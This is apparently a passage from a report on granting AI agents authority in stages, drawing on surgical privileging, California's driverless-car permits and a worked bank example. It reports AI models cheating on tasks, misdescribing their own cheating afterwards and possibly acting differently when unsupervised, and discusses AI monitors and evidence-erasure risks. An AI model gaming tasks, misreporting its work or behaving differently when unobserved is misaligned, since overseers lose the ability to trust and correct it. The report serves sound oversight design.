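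Surgeons also tend to take more care when a colleague is watching. A surgeon with a proctor beside her may prepare more thoroughly, or call for help sooner than she would at the end of a long day alone, but being watched doesn't make her hands steadier. Her proctored cases are therefore fairly good evidence of what she can do, but weaker evidence of what she will usually do. Similarly, an agent's supervised successes prove that it can handle those cases, but they don't by themselves show that it will keep doing so.

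The best reply is to remove the signs of supervision. A physician can approve or reject a renewal after the agent has finished its work, so the agent doesn't need to know whether anyone will check. Its prompt, tools and patient data should be identical with and without supervision. Once renewals take effect without approval, reviewers should pick their sample at random after the agent has made its decisions. Surgeons can see a proctor in the operating room, but hospitals could do something similar by recording every operation and reviewing a few recordings chosen at random.

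Reviewers can also measure how much a particular sign of supervision affects the agent by running it on the same past cases twice, once with a note that a physician will check its decisions and once without. If it makes more mistakes without the note, its supervised record overstates how well it works alone. Finding no difference would be reassuring only about that note, since the agent might respond to another sign that the reviewers didn't vary.

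### Complete logs

An agent is easier to review than a surgeon in several ways. After an operation, a reviewer often has to rely on the surgeon's own notes, whereas an agent's software can automatically record every document the agent opens, question it asks and action it takes.

This matters because an agent can get a good result by a bad method. With the ordinary prompt in Kouremetis's study, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but when the researchers audited the logs, they found that only 26.1% had been passed without cheating. A prescribing agent could similarly reach the right answer by copying an earlier doctor's decision without checking whether it still made sense.

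An agent's own account of its behaviour is unreliable. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when Britain's AI Security Institute asked models afterwards whether they had cheated, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time.

People can't read millions of logs, so the AI Security Institute used another AI to read each run's full sequence of reasoning and actions. To estimate how much cheating this monitor would miss, the institute tested it on examples that people had already identified. This is the same idea as planting errors in a physician's queue. The institute still treats its results as lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed some cheating.

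*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives some reason to trust logs. No agent in the collection effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. But an agent that had erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the collection, so the logs should be stored where the agent can't change them.

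Even a perfect log covers only what happened inside the system. A reviewer can't tell from it that a patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis, or that she stopped taking the drug a week later.

### Running the same case again

Unlike a surgeon, who can't operate on the same patient twice from the same starting point, an agent can repeat a case as often as reviewers like, and its answer may vary. Gray Swan repeated each version of its scenarios five times, according to Faisal. If an agent mishandles a certain case one time in ten, a single run has a 10% chance of revealing the problem, five runs have about a 41% chance, and 30 runs have about a 96% chance.

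Reviewers can also change one detail of a case and keep the rest. They might add kidney disease to a patient's record and see whether the agent stops renewing a drug that the kidneys clear. A hospital assessing a surgeon has to wait for two patients who differ in the right way, and they will usually differ in other ways too. But reviewers learn little about other patients from thirty runs of one case, so those runs shouldn't count as thirty cases towards a threshold.

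Trials on past cases let reviewers test an agent without risk to patients. The Fibresolve comparison used patients whose diagnoses doctors had already settled, and surgical tissue supported the diagnosis for 94.7% of them. A hospital could test every update to an agent this way before using it with patients. The hospital should regularly add new cases, because a developer who keeps adjusting an agent to do well on the same 300 patients may raise its score without improving the care it provides.

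Past cases are less useful for an agent that acts than for software that reads scans. A prescribing agent chooses which questions to ask, and an old record may not contain the patient's answers. The record also shows only what happened after the doctor's decision, so if the doctor stopped a drug the agent would have renewed, nobody knows how the patient would have fared on it.

An agent can also solve a test with information that wouldn't be available in the real setting, according to NIST, the US standards agency. In a medical record, that could be a note from the following week that mentions the patient's kidney failure. Reviewers have to remove everything written after the decision, including lab results and changes to the drug list.

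### More cases than any surgeon

An agent's greatest advantage over a surgeon is probably its number of cases. Most surgeons never do enough operations for a hospital to notice that a rare harm has doubled. An agent that caused one serious harm per 1,000 cases would cause about 100 in 100,000 cases. If the rate doubled, it would cause about 200, and chance could hardly explain the increase even if the harms clustered a little.

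A record this large also lets reviewers examine small groups of patients. If 2% of the agent's patients have severe kidney disease, 100,000 cases would include 2,000 such patients, while a surgeon's 55 cases would include about one. But someone has to find out what happened to these patients. If the company counts only the harms that patients report, and one in ten serious harms is reported, its records will show 10 of the 100 serious harms.

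## How could an AI agent earn authority step by step?

Most of a hospital's safeguards would work for an AI agent with some changes, and a few would work better than they do for surgeons. California already grants driverless cars permission in stages, but the published designs for similar systems for AI agents are almost entirely untested.

### Which surgical safeguards carry over?

| Safeguard for surgeons | Does it carry over? | Version for an agent |
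|---|---|---|
| Permission per procedure | Yes | A separate permission for each type of action |
| Review of every newcomer | Yes | Review of each new version, and at each new workplace |
| A reviewer who can stop the case | With changes | Approval for slow actions, automatic limits for fast ones |
| Case thresholds | With changes | A number that depends on the harm one error could do |
| Minimum recent practice | Not for the agent | Regular practice for the people who would replace it |
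| Triggers for renewed review | Yes | Software that withdraws the permission at once |
| Expiry | With changes | An end date, or earlier if the agent changes |
| Appeal | Mostly not | A hearing for the developer while the suspension continues |
| Shared record of past failures | Yes, but someone has to build it | Public entries by company, model and version |

Permission per procedure is easier to enforce for an agent than for a surgeon. A hospital's roster lists the operations a surgeon may perform, but it doesn't physically prevent her from starting another one. An agent needs an access key for every system it changes, and its owner can withhold the key. The key has to be narrow, though, because one that opens a whole database lets the agent edit records that nobody meant it to touch.

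Supervising an AI agent is harder than proctoring a surgeon because the agent may act too quickly for a reviewer to stop it. A proctor usually has time to speak up before a surgeon cuts the wrong duct, but an agent could send thousands of payments before a reviewer had read about the first. For fast actions, the agent's owner has to set limits in advance, such as a maximum number of payments per minute, and have software stop the agent when it reaches them. A person can then decide whether the agent should continue.

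Requiring a minimum amount of recent practice makes little sense for an agent, because a model doesn't get worse through lack of use. The systems around it do change, so its owner should test it on recent cases before it resumes a task after a long break. The rule matters more for people. An engineer who hasn't repaired a payment fault by hand for two years may struggle if the agent loses permission to make repairs, so she should keep doing some herself.

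A surgeon can appeal the loss of a privilege because it may end her career and because the colleagues who judged her may be her rivals. An agent has no livelihood to protect, but its developer has money at stake, and a competitor might file false complaints. The developer should therefore get a hearing, though it shouldn't delay the agent's suspension.

An end date is useful even if every update already triggers a review, because it makes someone check the record when there has been no update or warning.

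AI agents have no equivalent of the National Practitioner Data Bank. METR's collection of agent incidents is a start, but no law requires companies to report to it or consult it before they adopt an agent. A proper register should list every suspension, however short, to avoid a loophole like the data bank's 30-day rule.

### California's permits for driverless cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules for self-driving vehicles on April 28, 2026. A company needs three permits in turn, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The first allows testing with a safety driver, the second allows testing without a driver, and the third allows commercial service.

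According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), an ordinary car must complete 50,000 miles in each of the two testing stages, and a heavy truck must complete 500,000 in each. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) adds that at least 200,000 of the truck's one million total miles must be in California.

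California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the rules for commercial service. The test miles must cover all the conditions, including road types, in which the company intends its cars to drive. The company also submits data on collisions, hard braking and stranded vehicles, along with a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the cars are safe. The DMV may ask outside experts to check it.

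The mileage alone is weak evidence. If a car has no serious crash in 50,000 miles, the 95% upper limit on its serious crash rate is about one per 16,700 miles, a distance a typical American drives in little more than a year. The DMV therefore has to rely mostly on the safety case and on what happens later. To approve a permit, it must be satisfied that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk", which the rules don't define, as Covington notes. Like Utah's first prescribing contract, California's scheme has a case threshold but no clear pass mark.

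Some of the rules closely resemble surgical privileges. A company needs an amended permit before its cars use a new type of road, enter a new area or drive more than 15 miles per hour faster than the permit allows. For an ordinary car, the amendment normally requires another 25,000 test miles. But ordinary updates to the driving software aren't among the seven changes that require an amendment, so a system that has changed a lot can apparently keep its permit if it stays on the same roads. The permit also has no end date.

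The DMV can restrict a permit by area, road type, hours or number of cars, or require a person in the vehicle. It usually gives 30 days' notice. If the cars pose an "imminent hazard", it can restrict or suspend the permit immediately. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force in the meantime.

Cruise has received the heaviest penalty so far, losing both its commercial permit and its permit to test without a driver, according to the California State Assembly. Waymo, the largest operator, received a narrower restriction in November 2026.

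Waymo had begun offering freeway rides to the public a year earlier. Curry (2026) reports in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* that after 13 incidents involving construction zones in April and May, the company filed a software recall and kept its cars off freeways until it could update them. The cars later returned, but on November 5 three of them drove into an active closure on Highway 101, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11.

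Waymo can still carry passengers on other streets, and it plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo must prove its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before it can resume freeway service.

The DMV was right to act on near misses. Waymo says the Highway 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries. The DMV was also right to withdraw only the permission in doubt, as a hospital can withdraw a single privilege.

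The case also shows that driving many miles can reveal little about how a car handles rare situations. Waymo had driven 61.5 million miles since 2023, according to the California State Assembly, more than 1,200 times the 50,000-mile requirement. The company says it has 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that is right, closed freeway lanes are a tiny part of driving, so a car could handle them badly and still have an excellent average. Waymo's first fix didn't solve the problem, so an agent that loses a permission should have to succeed on new cases of the kind it got wrong before regaining it.

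California's rules may still change. The Teamsters union sued to have them repealed, days before the DMV issued the first permits to test self-driving trucks (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

### Designs for software agents

The most detailed design for software agents comes from the company Pheo. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose that an agent should hold a separate level of autonomy for each skill. There are four levels:

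- **Observe-only:** the agent watches a professional work and produces nothing.
- **Sandbox:** it writes drafts in isolation, and a supervisor reviews all of them.
- **Draft:** it prepares work for real use, but a person must approve each output before it takes effect.
- **Autonomous:** it acts alone under continuous monitoring, and a person steps in only for exceptions.

To leave the first level, the agent needs only a person's authorisation after a period of observation. Later promotions depend on the *correction rate*, the share of outputs that a person had to correct. The system calculates it for successive, non-overlapping batches of outputs. If ρ_t is the rate in the latest batch, the agent can move up only if:

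1. ρ_t < ρ_(t−3), so the rate is lower than it was three batches earlier;
2. ρ_t ≤ τ, where τ is a fixed limit;
3. enough of the outputs pass an automatic quality check, if a validated one exists; and
4. a person authorises the promotion.

Suppose each batch has 100 outputs and the limit is 3%. An agent that needed 8, 6, 4 and then 2 corrections meets the first two conditions. But an agent that needed no corrections in any batch fails the first condition, because zero isn't less than zero, so the formula as written would never promote it. An agent of constant quality would meet the first condition only by luck, slightly less than half the time. The bank or hospital using the formula should drop that condition once the rate is low enough.

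The agent automatically loses a level when its correction rate passes a second limit, or when new requests look too different from those it knows. To regain the level, it has to meet all the conditions again. It is sensible to make demotion easier than promotion, because an unnecessary demotion uses some review time, while a mistaken promotion can hurt someone. A falling correction rate may only mean that people are checking less, so Weber and Taneja also recommend planting errors periodically.

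Weber and Taneja did not test promotion or demotion, but they did test other parts of their system. In a pilot with 40 to 60 prompts per test, one AI model wrote answers and another scored them from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.717 when the system could only search a professional's material, and 0.957 after it turned that material into explicit guidance. When the prompts moved to a new topic, the average fell only to 0.930, but the score for giving a clear next step fell to 0.770. Switching to another method raised the next-step score to 0.905. The pilot is too small to prove much, and no human judged the answers, but it illustrates how an average can stay high while one ability declines seriously.

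Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy by the role it leaves to its user:

| Level | The user's role | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps when the user asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice |
| 4 | Approver | Asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential |
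| 5 | Observer | Works alone, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

They treat the level of autonomy as a design choice, separate from ability. A very capable agent can work at level 1, much as a skilled surgeon new to a hospital can work under a proctor.

They also propose *autonomy certificates*. A developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent never acts above a certain level. The body would run its own private tests before issuing a certificate. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and working environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed. Minor updates could go through faster.

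A certificate from an outside body would solve part of the identity problem, since a clinic would know which version the body had tested. But the certificate only limits how independently an agent acts, and doesn't show that it acts well. For example, a level 4 agent could ask for approval at the right moments and still recommend the wrong drug.

The proposed test of autonomy has a similar weakness. Evaluators first run the agent with no help, then add more help in each round until its success rate reaches a set threshold. An agent that reaches the threshold without help counts as level 5. If the threshold were 90%, the test would not measure whether the other 10% of tasks ended in a harmless delay or a disaster. Feng and colleagues present the certificates and the test as proposals and do not report trying either one.

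*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) describes a clinical framework that is more cautious about the highest level but vaguer about how to reach it. At first, the AI only monitors patients' information and raises alerts. After "sufficient confirmation of reliability", it may recommend actions, which clinicians review. After "convincing confirmation of safe and stable behavior", it may take a limited part in clinical operations, still under supervision.

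The framework lists useful things to measure, such as how often reviewers change the AI's output, how long each review takes, and how often the AI stays within its permitted actions. It sets no values for any of them and leaves their validation to future research. A hospital could therefore use the framework to decide what to record but not when to promote an AI. The framework's top level is less ambitious than the last phase of Utah's prescribing trial. It is also close to the limit of current practice. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 300 studies, found no medical agent that fully manages a clinical workflow by itself.

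### An agent that changes a bank's payment systems

None of these designs includes a method for deciding how large a case threshold should be, but an example from outside medicine shows one way to do it. Suppose a bank wants an agent to maintain the systems that carry its customers' payments. The numbers below are illustrative.

The bank first divides the job into five permissions and ranks them by how much harm an error could do and how easily the bank could undo it. To keep the units simple, it converts lost money into the staff hours it would buy.

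| Permission | Can the bank undo it? | Cost of one harmful error |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a stalled service | Yes, within minutes | 5 hours |
| Choose which network carries a payment | Yes, but some payments will be late | 40 hours |
| Change the fraud checks | Yes, but stolen money rarely comes back | 1,000 hours |
| Release new payment software | Usually, but staff must recover duplicate payments | 2,000 hours |
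| Correct customers' balances | Slowly, one account at a time | 10,000 hours |

The agent never gets permission to change its own logs, limits or permissions. For everything else, there are three stages:

1. **Rehearsal.** The agent handles 100 past faults on a copy of the payment system. It moves on if none of its changes would have caused harm, which makes a harmful error rate above about 3% unlikely.
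2. **Approval.** An engineer approves every change before it takes effect. The agent moves on once it has enough clean cases and the reviewers have caught at least 28 of 30 planted errors. Reviewers who catch only 80% of errors would pass that test about 4% of the time.
3. **Sampling.** The agent acts alone, and engineers review a random 20% of its changes the next working day. In the first month they review all of them, in case it behaves differently without approval.

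The bank can calculate how many clean cases are enough by comparing the costs of the last two stages. Let *r* be the time needed to review a change, *k* the cost of a harmful error and *e* the agent's rate of harmful errors. Assume that reviewers catch 80% of errors before they take effect. The average cost of each change is then

r + 0.2ek with approval, and 0.2r + ek with sampling.

Sampling saves 80% of the review time but lets through all the errors that approval would have caught. It takes less time overall when the agent's error rate, *e*, is less than *r/k*. For network choices, *r* is 15 minutes and *k* is 40 hours, so *e* has to be below 0.625%. The bank needs about 3*k/r* clean cases to be 95% confident of that, by the 3/*n* shortcut.

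| Permission | Changes a month | Review time for each | Clean cases needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a service | 600 | 5 minutes | 180 | 9 days |
| Choose a network | 200 | 15 minutes | 480 | 2.4 months |
| Change fraud checks | 100 | 30 minutes | 6,000 | 5 years |
| Release software | 80 | 1 hour | 6,000 | 6 years |
| Correct balances | 20 | 3 hours, split between two people | 10,000 | 42 years |

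The agent could soon restart services and choose networks on its own. The other three permissions would stay at the approval stage, since the bank will probably replace the agent's model long before it has 6,000 clean cases. As with prescriptions, the cases must also be varied.

For the riskier permissions, the bank would do better to limit the damage from errors than to wait for a longer record. It could release new software to 1% of payments for an hour before extending it to the rest. If this cut the time lost to a harmful error from 2,000 hours to 100, the agent would need about 300 clean releases, or less than four months' work. Hospitals have no equivalent, because a surgeon can't limit the harm from an operation by first trying it on a small scale.

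The reviewers should be the bank's own payment engineers, with a fraud specialist for changes to fraud checks and someone from finance for corrections to balances. None of them should work for the agent's developer or earn a bonus for approving more changes. The bank's risk department, which doesn't benefit from faster changes, should plant the errors and authorise each promotion.

Software withdraws a permission immediately if:

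- the agent attempts an action outside its permissions or tries to alter its logs;
- the number of failed payments doubles within ten minutes of a change, in which case the software also reverses the change; or
- one change costs the bank more than $10,000.

Reviewing a sample of changes is a slower check. For network choices, the bank returns the agent to the approval stage if reviewers find two harmful errors in a sample of 120 changes taken over three months. An agent with an error rate of 3% would fail this check about seven times in eight, and one with a rate of 0.3% would fail about one time in twenty. The bank could watch the agent more closely with one of the sequential tests that hospitals use for surgeons.

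After a suspension, the agent has to practice handling the kind of fault that caused it and complete a full set of clean cases again. Every permission expires after a year unless the risk department renews it.

### Can review cost more than the agent saves?

A company may gain nothing from an agent if people have to check everything it does. Zabolotnii and colleagues cite evidence that physicians still spend considerable time checking AI-written reports, even when the quality is high, because they remain responsible for them. For the bank, whether the agent saves time depends on the permission. The table compares the monthly hours its staff would need to do the work by hand with the hours they would need to review the agent.

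| Permission | Doing the work by hand | Approving every change | With sampling where the agent has earned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a service | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Choose a network | 150 | 50 | 10 |
| Change fraud checks | 150 | 50 | 50 |
| Release software | 480 | 80 | 80 |
| Correct balances | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| **Total** | **940** | **290** | **210** |

With full approval, the agent saves 650 hours a month, and sampling raises this to 730, so most of the saving comes from having the agent do the work rather than from supervising it less. Setting up the system also takes time. If each planted error takes an hour to write, the 60 needed for the first two permissions would take 60 hours, which the bank would recover within days.

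The objection is right about correcting customers' balances. Checking a correction takes as long as making one, and the agent would need decades to earn less supervision, so the bank should leave that job to people.

Errors can take up far more time than review. Suppose 1% of the agent's software releases contain a harmful error and reviewers miss a fifth of them. The bank would lose an average of 320 hours a month to the missed errors, out of the 400 that the agent saves on releases. The agent is still worth having if the bank's engineers make harmful errors just as often and their colleagues miss as many, but it saves much less time if the engineers make half as many. The bank should measure its engineers' error rate before it judges the agent's. Many companies already have a second engineer check important changes, so part of the 290 hours of review may not be new work either.

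Zabolotnii and colleagues suggest using cheaper AI models to screen most cases and stronger ones to examine the doubtful ones, so that people see only what is risky or unresolved. This could save a lot of time. But the screening models should be tested with planted errors as much as human reviewers are, and they may miss the agent's mistakes if they are based on the same model as the agent.

This problem may be harder for medical agents. If a physician needs three minutes to renew a prescription and two to check an AI's renewal, an AI whose every renewal must be checked saves only one minute per patient. The company running the AI then earns little until supervision is reduced, so it has a strong financial reason to push for early promotion. Someone who doesn't share in the savings should decide when to promote the AI.
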